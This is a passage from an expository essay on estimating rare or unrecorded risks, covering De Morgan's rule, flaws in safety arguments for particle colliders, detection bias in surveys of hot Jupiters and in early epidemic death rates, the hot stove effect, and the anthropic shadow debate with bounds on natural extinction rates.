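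Someone who has never heard of pandas can't assign a probability to seeing one. Zabell asks how such a person could reason consistently about what he calls "an outcome for which no slot has been provided".

Laplace's rule of succession has a version for t listed kinds. After N observations, a kind seen n times has probability (n + 1)/(N + t). These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for new kinds. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more slot, so that the next observation is of a new kind with probability

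1/(N + t + 1).

Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and one ball of each known colour. After each draw, the player puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour or, if the ball was black, one of a new colour. The black ball's share shrinks with every draw but never reaches zero.

De Morgan gave no clear reason for his extra slot. Zabell gives one by using the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman's work to assign probabilities to patterns of sightings rather than to named kinds. Before he sets out, the traveller can ask how likely the third animal is to be of the same kind as the first, or of a kind he hasn't yet seen. If the order of the sightings makes no difference to him, the probability of a pattern depends only on how many kinds appear once, how many appear twice, and so on.

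Kingman's theory implies that in an endless series a new kind either never appears again or recurs infinitely often. One sighting can't settle which, much as one surprise can't show whether it was a harbinger or an aberration. Kingman also found a standard way to express ignorance about how common the various kinds are. With no kinds listed in advance, it gives a new kind the probability

θ/(N + θ),

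where θ is a number that measures how much variety the observer expects. If θ is 1, this is De Morgan's rule.

Zabell concludes that the rule is far from arbitrary, which is fair for its form but not for the value of θ. After the 100 accident reports, θ = 1 gives a new cause a probability of about 1%, while Good–Turing gives 12%. An observer with θ = 1 expects only about five different causes in 100 reports, but these reports contain 19 rare causes alone. A θ of about 14 would give roughly 12%. With θ fixed, the probability of a new kind depends only on the number of observations. This is odd, because Zabell criticises an older theory for ignoring how many kinds appeared once or twice, which Turing had shown to be informative.

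The formula also implies that new kinds become rarer as the record grows. This suits a region with a fixed set of animals, but perhaps not an industry that keeps introducing new machines. Zabell mentions a model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers in which the probability of a new kind doesn't fall to zero.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Good–Turing and De Morgan's rule need a series of cases. For a one-off risk, such as a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, people rely on a calculation, and the unlisted possibility may be a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report putting the risk at one in a billion gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

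P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the report's figure would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If 10⁻⁴⁰ replaces 10⁻⁹ and the two guesses about flaws stay the same, the total is still one in a million.

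Ord and colleagues sort flaws into three types:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth, so he couldn't have allowed for it.
- **Model.** American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
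- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an influential analysis put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would make the chance of a flaw 0.3%. Two researchers did find a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis used the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the fact that nobody could have observed the outcome if the Earth had not survived.

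### Choosing the last two numbers

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes. One statistical model estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Compared with these figures, a P(not A) of one in a thousand looks optimistic, but the figures come from medicine, and a safety case that many physicists have checked might be less likely to contain a mistake.

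P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, partly because "not A" covers everything from a slip that changes nothing to a complete misunderstanding of the physics. Counting small slips as flaws raises P(not A), so it should also lower P(X|not A). It may help to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem if nobody had ever made the argument. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In the collider case, correcting the flaw led to an even lower estimate, below 10⁻¹² per year. The table shows how much the result depends on the value chosen for P(X|not A) when the report's own figure is 10⁻⁹.

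| P(not A) | P(X\|not A) | P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

So the thousandfold increase is an illustration, not a general correction for safety reports. Ord and colleagues make better use of the formula when they work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, then with 6.5 billion people at stake, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. Many physicists would probably think it obvious, but they would have to give a reason that did not depend on the safety report.

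A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report's figure, but it could be lower by at most one in a billion and higher by far more. Safety arguments can still be useful despite the possibility of error, because if one independent argument fails, another may hold. The collider's defenders argued that any black holes would evaporate, and separately that stable ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed certain dense stars. However, arguments by people with the same training may share errors, as programs written by separate teams do.

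The reasoning also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Ord and colleagues reply that even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ was right, the overall estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. This is still a hundred times the report's figure.

A more serious worry is that the argument could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss overrides every ordinary consideration. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils but doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism must be before it counts, which the collider's critics and defenders disagreed about.

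Someone who regards P(X|not A) as a case of Knightian uncertainty might refuse to give it a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Decisions often don't require an exact number. If the largest acceptable risk is one in ten million and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the person deciding only needs to judge whether the risk given a flaw is above or below one in 10,000.

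## Why the first cases found can be unrepresentative

The Good–Turing estimate works only if the cause of an accident doesn't affect its chance of being recorded, but it usually does. Investigators will hear about a crash that kills fifty people, but a valve that sticks for a second may never appear in a report. The first cases on record therefore tend to be the easiest to notice.

Suppose a type makes up a share s of all cases, and observers notice a fraction a of the cases of that type and a fraction b of all the others. The type's share of the record is

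sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

The table applies this to 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Dangerous cases noticed | Harmless cases noticed | Dangerous on record | Harmless on record | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

A disease that sends a few people to hospital and gives everyone else a mild cough will produce a record like the one with 48%. Fraud may produce a record like the one with 0.1%, because the worst offenders try hardest to hide.

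If observers notice a dangerous case with probability a and a harmless one with probability b, the odds of danger in their record are the true odds multiplied by a/b. When they are 90 times as likely to notice a dangerous case, true odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99. The distortion depends only on this ratio, so it is the same whether they notice 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones, or 9% and 0.1%.

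Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't help. With 189 cases on record, the usual 95% confidence interval for the dangerous share runs from about 40% to 55%. With 18,900, it runs from 47% to 48%, which looks far more reliable but is still far from 1%. Pooling worked for the towns' flood records, but observers who use the same detection method will all err in the same direction.

### The first planets around other stars

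In 1995 astronomers announced a planet orbiting 51 Pegasi, a star much like the Sun. The planet has at least half Jupiter's mass but orbits its star in 4.2 days, whereas Jupiter takes almost 12 years. Astronomers call a giant planet this close to its star a hot Jupiter.

Astronomers found the planet orbiting 51 Pegasi by measuring the star's motion. A planet's gravity makes its star move in a small orbit, and astronomers can calculate the star's speed towards or away from Earth from slight shifts in the colour of its light. This speed is proportional to the planet's mass and inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the star. The planet makes 51 Pegasi move at about 55 metres per second. If it were 100 times farther out, roughly where Jupiter is in our solar system, the star would move at only 5.5 metres per second, and astronomers would have to watch for more than a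 decade to see one full orbit.

Astronomers understood this bias from the start. In 1996 Cochran, Hatzes and colleagues pointed out in *The Discovery of a Planetary Companion to 16 Cygni B* that massive planets in close orbits "will be the first systems detected". Of the eight earlier discoveries the paper listed, one of them unconfirmed, four were like the planet of 51 Pegasi. By March 2000 astronomers knew of 34 planets. Perryman's review from that year, *Extra-solar planets*, lists nine that were closer to their stars than a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. The review says that about two thirds of the 34 were closer to their stars than Mercury is to the Sun, but its own table shows 18, or just over half.

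To find out how common hot Jupiters are, astronomers had to count the stars without one. In *The Frequency of Hot Jupiters Orbiting Nearby Solar-Type Stars*, Wright, Marcy and colleagues (2012) took 836 stars that their team had observed at least five times, which is enough to reveal a hot Jupiter. They left out stars that the team had begun to watch only because someone else had found a planet there. Ten of the 836 stars (1.2%) had a hot Jupiter. When the researchers slightly relaxed their limits on brightness and colour, the rate rose to about 1.5%, probably because this let in stars that the team had chosen for being likely to have planets. Hot Jupiters made up about 20% of known planets at the time, so the catalogue made them seem much more typical than they were.

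More recent surveys look for the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. *Constraining Tidal Migration with the Hot Jupiter Population* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses 368 hot Jupiters that NASA's TESS space telescope detected among 919,600 stars. That is only 0.04% of the stars, but only roughly one in ten hot Jupiters passes in front of its star as seen from Earth. To learn how many of those the search misses, astronomers add artificial dips to real measurements and check how many it recovers, which in this case was 97%. Correcting for both the planets that don't pass in front of their stars and those the search misses gives a rate of about 0.4%.

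In *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars*, Cui, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) get almost the same answer, 0.39%, from a sample of about two million stars. They also estimate that every 100 stars have, on average, 9.4 planets with orbits of up to 16 days and between 2 and 20 times the Earth's radius. So hot Jupiters are only about 4% of these planets, and a smaller share of all planets. According to *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars II* (2026), most estimates of the hot Jupiter rate for stars roughly like the Sun lie between 0.3% and 0.6%.

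The two methods still disagree somewhat. *Exploring the Dependence of Hot Jupiter Occurrence Rates on Stellar Mass* (2022) gives a typical rate of 0.8% to 1.2% for surveys that measure the star's motion, about twice the rate for surveys that look for dimming. One suggested reason is that surveys of bright nearby stars include too many stars rich in heavy elements, where hot Jupiters are more common. But the TESS stars are also bright and nearby, and they give the lower rate. Chance may explain part of the gap, since ten planets is a small sample.

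Although the early planet discoveries were a bad guide to how common each kind of planet is, they were very useful for showing what kinds are possible. Most theorists had expected giant planets to form and stay far from their stars, although Perryman notes that Otto Struve had suggested in 1952 that a planet might orbit at a fiftieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. One confirmed hot Jupiter showed that the usual theory was incomplete, however rare such planets turned out to be. A method that finds extreme cases first is therefore useful for learning whether they exist.

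### Death rates early in an epidemic

When a new disease appears, health authorities urgently want to know the case fatality risk, the probability that a person with the disease dies of it. The obvious estimate is reported deaths divided by reported cases. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) explains two reasons this estimate can be badly wrong, one that makes it too high and one that makes it too low.

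An early estimate of a disease's fatality rate is too low if many of the patients who will die are still alive. Suppose cases double every two weeks, and each death is reported three weeks after the case. The deaths so far then come from cases reported at least three weeks ago, when the total was smaller by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Dividing deaths so far by cases so far therefore underestimates the fatality rate by the same factor. The error is larger if the epidemic spreads faster or the delay is longer, and it shrinks as the epidemic slows.

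Early figures understated the death rate from SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread to several countries in 2003. In late March, reported deaths were about 4% of reported cases. In May, the World Health Organization raised its estimate to 14–15% after allowing for patients who were still ill. Over the whole outbreak, there were 774 deaths among 8,096 probable cases, or 9.6%, which was more than double the March figure but somewhat below the May estimate.

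Counting only patients who have died or recovered is a simple way to correct for deaths not yet reported, but it can overestimate the fatality rate when recoveries take longer to report than deaths. Suppose 10% of patients die, cases double every two weeks, and authorities learn of deaths after two weeks and of recoveries after four. Of 1,000 listed cases, 500 are at least two weeks old and 250 are at least four weeks old, so the list shows 50 deaths and 225 recoveries. Dividing deaths by all cases gives 5%, and dividing them by resolved cases gives 18%. A better method is to estimate how long deaths and recoveries take, then calculate how many of the eventual deaths should have happened by now. This also goes wrong if the early data on delays are poor, as they often are, because they too omit patients who take a long time to die.

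An early estimate of a disease's risk of death is too high if mild cases go unnoticed. In early May 2009, about 3% or 4% of people in Mexico with laboratory-confirmed cases of the new H1N1 influenza had died, but most people with mild illness had never been tested. Later that month, Christophe Fraser and colleagues used infections among travellers who had left Mexico to estimate how many people there had caught the virus, and put the risk of death at about 0.4%. Later that year, Anne Presanis and colleagues used American data to estimate a risk of about 0.05% or less for people with symptoms.

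Some of that fall reflects a change in who counts as a case. Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish the risk among everyone infected from the risk among people with symptoms, and both can differ greatly from the risk among people with a positive test. The populations also differed. But the early figure clearly greatly overstated the risk to an ordinary person who caught the virus.

Data on travellers helped because countries with few cases tested arrivals carefully, so they missed fewer mild infections than Mexico did. For the American estimate, the researchers combined several sources, each of which was fairly complete for one level of severity. For example, if 1% of people with symptoms go to hospital and 5% of those die, the risk of death for people with symptoms is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. This method doesn't require a complete count of mild cases, but it does require an estimate of the share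 of people with symptoms who go to hospital.

Both errors can occur at once. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* cites H1N1 as well as SARS as an example of the delay. Suppose a virus kills one in 1,000 of the people it infects, and authorities eventually record 80% of the fatal infections but only 4% of the others. About 2% of the recorded patients would eventually die. If half of those deaths have yet to happen, the crude figure is about 1%, ten times the true risk. An analyst who corrects only for the delay will raise the estimate to about 2%, which is even further from the true risk.

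A high early death rate may also be accurate. With H5N1 influenza, some analysts suspected that the rate was high because mild cases had been missed, but Lipsitch and colleagues report that later work refuted this. Severe cases are easier to notice, but we can't infer from this how many mild ones there are.

Selective recording can make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill, half of them go to hospital, and 20% of each half die, so hospital care makes no difference. The authorities record every hospital patient. Among those who stay at home, they record all 100 deaths but only 100 of the 400 survivors. In the database, 20% of hospital patients died, compared with 50% of those who stayed at home. Lipsitch and colleagues warn that Ebola data may have this problem, since patients who died or went to hospital were more likely to be recorded.

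### The hot stove effect

People also distort their own records when they use early results to decide what to try again. Mark Twain observed that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never do so again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Someone who starts badly with an option avoids it and never discovers that it was better than it seemed, whereas someone who starts unusually well keeps choosing it, and further experience lowers their estimate of it.

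Suppose 1,000 people try a restaurant where half of all meals are good. The 500 whose first meal is bad never return and believe that all its meals are bad. The 500 whose first meal is good go back nine times, and on average 5.5 of their 10 meals are good. A poll of all the diners would therefore find that, on average, they think 27.5% of the meals are good. Counting the meals instead would give the right answer, because about 2,750 of the 5,500 meals eaten were good.

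Denrell and March show that the effect biases people against risky options and new ones. Risky options have more variable results, so they are more likely to start badly. Ordinary learning from personal experience can therefore be enough to make a person seem to dislike risk or change.

People can underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after a bad start, rather than giving it up completely. Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The true average payoff is zero, but people's final averages have a mean of −0.141, and about 59% are negative.

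The reason is that later draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten further draws with an expected value of zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one further draw brings it only to −2/3. In general, with k draws at first, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, the expected error is

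−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error disappears if h and l are equal, and it gets worse as the payoffs become more variable.

The bias also reverses if people sample more after a bad start. A factory that runs extra tests only when the first few go badly will, on average, overrate its products, because the extra tests dilute only the unlucky early results.

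Denrell shows that Bayes' rule only partly protects learners from this problem, even though it takes account of how little evidence a small sample provides. He gives each learner an option whose true average comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the learners know this. The average of their final beliefs is zero, as it should be. But with the same rule of ten more draws or one, 53.4% of them end up believing that their option is below zero, although only half of the options are. The share rises to 57.7% when the payoffs vary more.

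The two results are compatible because the pessimists' beliefs are milder. They have seen only three payoffs, so they stay close to their prior, while the optimists have seen twelve and can be confident that their option is very good. I would not call the pessimists irrational, and *bias* is a slightly misleading word here, since each holds the best estimate the evidence allows. As with the towns, the practical danger comes from taking a vote.

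The hot stove effect can make people exaggerate rare harms. Suppose an outcome has probability p on each trial, and each person continues until it happens once, stops, and estimates its probability as one divided by the number of trials. The average estimate is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

For a 10% outcome this is about 26%, and for a 1% outcome about 4.7%.

Small samples usually lead people to underestimate rare outcomes, but avoiding an option after a bad result can have the opposite effect. If the rare outcome is bad, people who haven't yet experienced it underestimate its likelihood, while people who have experienced it avoid the option and go on overestimating it. If the rare outcome is a prize, both effects lead people to avoid the option, because most don't see the prize in their first few tries and then stop trying.

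In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) tested whether small samples or the hot stove effect influences choices more. In Kyoto, 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. The students saw only the payoff from the button they pressed. If small samples mattered more, the students should have favoured the gamble, because a zero is rare. If the hot stove effect mattered more, they should have favoured the safe 3. They chose the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, and Fujikawa concludes that the two effects are about equally important. When the gamble was a 10% chance of 32 points, both effects favoured the safe button, and the students chose the gamble 22% of the time.

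The conclusion is plausible but the evidence for it is weak. The 48% and the 63% come from separate experiments with different participants, and students who pressed buttons at random would also have chosen the gamble about half the time. The individual results are stronger evidence, because six of the 42 students pressed the risky button no more than twice in 400 rounds, roughly what we'd expect if an early bad result had put them off. But the hot stove effect can't explain two of those six, who never pressed the button and so never had a bad result from it.

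Showing people what the other button would have paid removes the hot stove effect, because avoiding an option then no longer hides its results. The effect of small samples persisted in the experiments Hertwig and Erev reviewed, where people saw both payoffs, so it doesn't depend on avoidance.

### Correcting the record

If observers know how likely they were to notice each type of case, they can divide each count by that probability. In the record that was 48% dangerous, 90 dangerous cases divided by 0.9 gives 100, and 99 harmless cases divided by 0.01 gives 9,900. The true share of dangerous cases is therefore 1%. But this result is sensitive to the smaller probability. If observers had actually noticed 2% of the harmless cases, the same record would imply only 4,950 harmless cases, and the true share of dangerous ones would be about 2%.

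Astronomers can measure these probabilities by adding simulated planets to their data. Cui and colleagues also simulated several kinds of false alarm, such as pairs of stars that eclipse each other, to check how well their methods distinguished these from planets. This only works for kinds of cases that someone has thought of and can describe well enough to simulate.

Another approach is to keep only the cases that observers would have noticed anyway. *Predictions for the frequency and orbital radii of massive extrasolar planets* compares only planets massive enough for a survey to detect at any distance it covers, so that close ones are not overrepresented. This requires less knowledge of the detection rates, but it discards many planets and gives no information about the small ones.

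Random sampling avoids the problem by choosing cases before anyone knows what type they are. Used alone, it requires a large sample when the outcome is rare. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a random sample of 300 would contain only about three of them. In an epidemic, however, researchers need a random sample only to estimate the number of infections, which are common. Suppose a city of a million people has 2,000 confirmed cases and 100 deaths, which suggests a 5% risk of death. Researchers test the blood of 1,000 randomly chosen residents for antibodies and find that 100 had been infected. That implies about 100,000 infections in the city, so if the authorities have recorded all the deaths, the risk is about 0.1%. The sample of 1,000 alone would probably have contained no deaths.

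Because deaths lag behind cases, analysts need complete follow-up. They can count only cases old enough for any death to be on record, or follow a group of people from before they fall ill, such as healthy contacts of known patients. Lipsitch and colleagues recommend such groups because researchers find the members without regard to how ill they later become. But few suitable cases are available when the answer matters most. If an epidemic doubles every two weeks, only one case in eight is at least six weeks old.

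The hot stove effect disappears if people fix the number of trials in advance and stick to it. This means eating more bad meals, and Denrell and March accept that any protection against rejecting good options too early also makes people persist longer with bad ones. That is reasonable when choosing a restaurant, but when a bad result does serious harm, as with a hot stove, it is better to learn from other people's trials, as long as people with bad results are as likely to report them as people with good results.

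All these corrections require every type of case to have some chance of being recorded. If a disaster kills everyone who could have reported it, that chance is zero, so there are no recorded cases from which to estimate how many occurred.

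## Disasters that leave no one to record them

Anyone who studies the Earth's past will find that no eruption or asteroid has wiped out humanity. They would find this even if such disasters were common, because nobody would be left to study the past on a planet where one had happened.

Survivorship bias is the error of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced a danger. Someone who interviewed only returning soldiers, for example, might conclude that wars are safe. Treating humanity's long survival as a sign that extinction is unlikely looks like the same error, but researchers disagree about whether it is.

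### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we underestimate the risk of some disasters when we judge it by how often they happened in the past. We could not find these disasters in our past because we would not be here if they had happened. The paper calls them the anthropic shadow.

In their simplest model, P is the probability that a disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and Q is the probability that observers survive it. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. On 500 of them there is no eruption. The other 500 have one, and observers survive on 50. So 550 planets still have observers, and 50 of those, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

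PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

The true probability of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times the share that survivors find. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate such risks, and that the error is larger for deadlier disasters. If Q is zero, no survivor finds an eruption, and they think we can then learn nothing about the risk from history.

Ćirković and colleagues expect this shadow to matter for hazards that could have killed our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. Their best example is supervolcanoes. Estimates for asteroids and exploding stars depend less on the Earth's own history, because astronomers can also count asteroids with telescopes and look for exploding stars in other galaxies. Ćirković and colleagues see a possible sign of the shadow in the lack of giant recent craters among those known, but giant impacts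 are so rare that we would expect none in a short recent period anyway.

### Survival as evidence of low risk

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 9% but not the conclusion. The 9% is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is one half. But they have to infer P from what they found and from the fact that they survived, which is more likely if eruptions are rare.

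Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2, and both seem equally likely at first. Life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, life still exists, and geologists find traces of exactly one eruption.

| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Given survival, exactly one eruption on record | 9.9% | 39% |
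| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

Given survival, the single eruption favours 1 in 2 by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival itself favours 1 in 11 by about 280 to one, so together they favour 1 in 11 by 72 to one. Someone who saw one head in 11 tosses of a coin would get exactly the same odds, even though the tosses have no effect on who survives to see them.

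The two effects cancel because life survives k eruptions with probability Qᵏ, whatever the value of P. This factor multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis about P equally, so it drops out of Bayes' rule.

The more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same property. It gives the probability of surviving N periods with k disasters on record as

C(N, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues use, the expected value of P is (k + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it has no correction for how deadly the disasters are, so their own formula supports Thomas.

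Thomas accepts that survivorship bias exists. In his example, David seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. David learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence that the diet is healthy. Whether survival is evidence therefore depends on how the survivors came to be in the sample.

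### Where the two sides differ

Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to explain why survivors should ignore the first row of the table. One possible reason is that we could never have observed our own non-existence, so we should not treat our existence as evidence.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests this idea with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep their gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about one time in 1,000 for those who switch. If survival were no evidence of which gun they had, players would have no reason to prefer keeping it. A commenter who had defended taking existence for granted gave up the argument after discussing this example.

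Thomas argues for the same conclusion with two observers. Jack lives on Earth. Jill lives on Mars, which in this example has no risk of extinction, so she would still be there if an eruption had ended life on Earth. Jill can obviously treat the Earth's survival as evidence about eruptions. Jack has the same geological record and can know everything she knows, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That difference doesn't make any value of P more likely, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate.

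The other way to defend the shadow is to assume that we resemble David's centenarians. Crisford finds that the shadow returns if there are a great many inhabited planets and we regard ourselves as random members of a group that includes only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Some planets will then reach that point whatever P is, so our having reached it is no evidence about P. The only remaining evidence is the second row of the table, which favours the higher risk.

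Philosophers call such a group a reference class. This one is very narrow, and it is hard to say what "the same point" means for aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after their planet formed or 100,000 years after they began to speak. Crisford adds that in earlier work Bostrom wanted scientists to trust this kind of reasoning only when the result doesn't depend much on the reference class.

Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applies the two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if they were a random observer in a universe picked according to its prior probability. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to universes with more observers. In Taylor's example, there is one inhabited world, and the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction,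 with equal prior probabilities. Once people know that they live after the Cold War, both rules give odds of 90 to one for the lower risk, which is the ratio of the two chances of survival, 90% and 1%.

Thomas's argument also assumes that people should stick to the known chances of an event, such as an eruption, even when it can change how many people will ever live. He expects people to dispute this. Suppose a woman starts by imagining that she could be anyone who will ever live. Finding out who she is then favours hypotheses on which fewer people exist, because she was more likely to be that particular person in a small population. If she reasons like this, she can't always treat a fair coin as having even odds when billions of births depend on the toss. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on such speculation.

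These underlying questions are still open in 2026, though recent papers discuss them in relation to life in the universe rather than extinction. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) rejects the view that the existence of life is only a starting assumption, and acknowledges that its argument depends on this rejection. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats the choice of reference class as a problem for many attempts to formalise such reasoning. Thomas and Crisford have the better case on the narrower question of the shadow, because their opponents need either a rule that makes a roulette player indifferent between the two guns or a reference class that nobody has clearly defined.

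### The collider argument again

The dispute affects one argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. They pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could produce, without triggering it. Ćirković and colleagues object, as critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider's safety analysis did, that nobody could have observed the Earth being destroyed this way. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival is still good evidence that such collisions are safe.

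Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because those planets had more time to produce observers before being destroyed. The Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that the typical time before such an event is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a limit of 4.5 billion years directly from the Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction, which may be unnecessary, changes the limit by less than a factor of two in this case.

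### A limit on natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival to put an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A high enough rate would make our survival so far very unlikely. The table gives the yearly rates at which the probability of surviving this long would have been one in ten or one in a million.

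| Length of record | One in ten | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, from fossils in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, from the origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it likely that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century, and almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. Like the rule of three, these limits don't account for the prior. Their advantage is that they cover hazards nobody has thought of, because our ancestors survived those too.

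The limits based on the whole genus are less convincing. Several species of *Homo* existed for much of those 2 million years, and the genus survived the loss of *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. Its record is therefore better evidence of the risk of losing every species at once than of the risk to any one of them. Someone could apply the same method starting from the first mammals and get a far lower limit.

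### Testing the limit for survivorship bias

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered whether the anthropic shadow biases their limits. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to date its own fossils will find that it is old. They modelled this by adding a random delay before humans become observers and taking it as given that humans survived the delay.

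If early humans became observers through a single chance step, the bias is small. Even if that step would normally take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises by less than a factor of two, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 by about a fifth. This is because a high extinction rate leaves little time for the step to happen, so any observers would see a very short past. For example, if humans typically died out after 1,000 years and normally needed a million years to become observers, the few who succeeded would have done so after about 1,000 years on average. Our past is long, so a high extinction rate is still unlikely.

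The bias becomes severe only if early observers are almost impossible. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would find at least that much history, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million), and it would be very overconfident to call the early development of science even less likely than that. They also point out that some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago.

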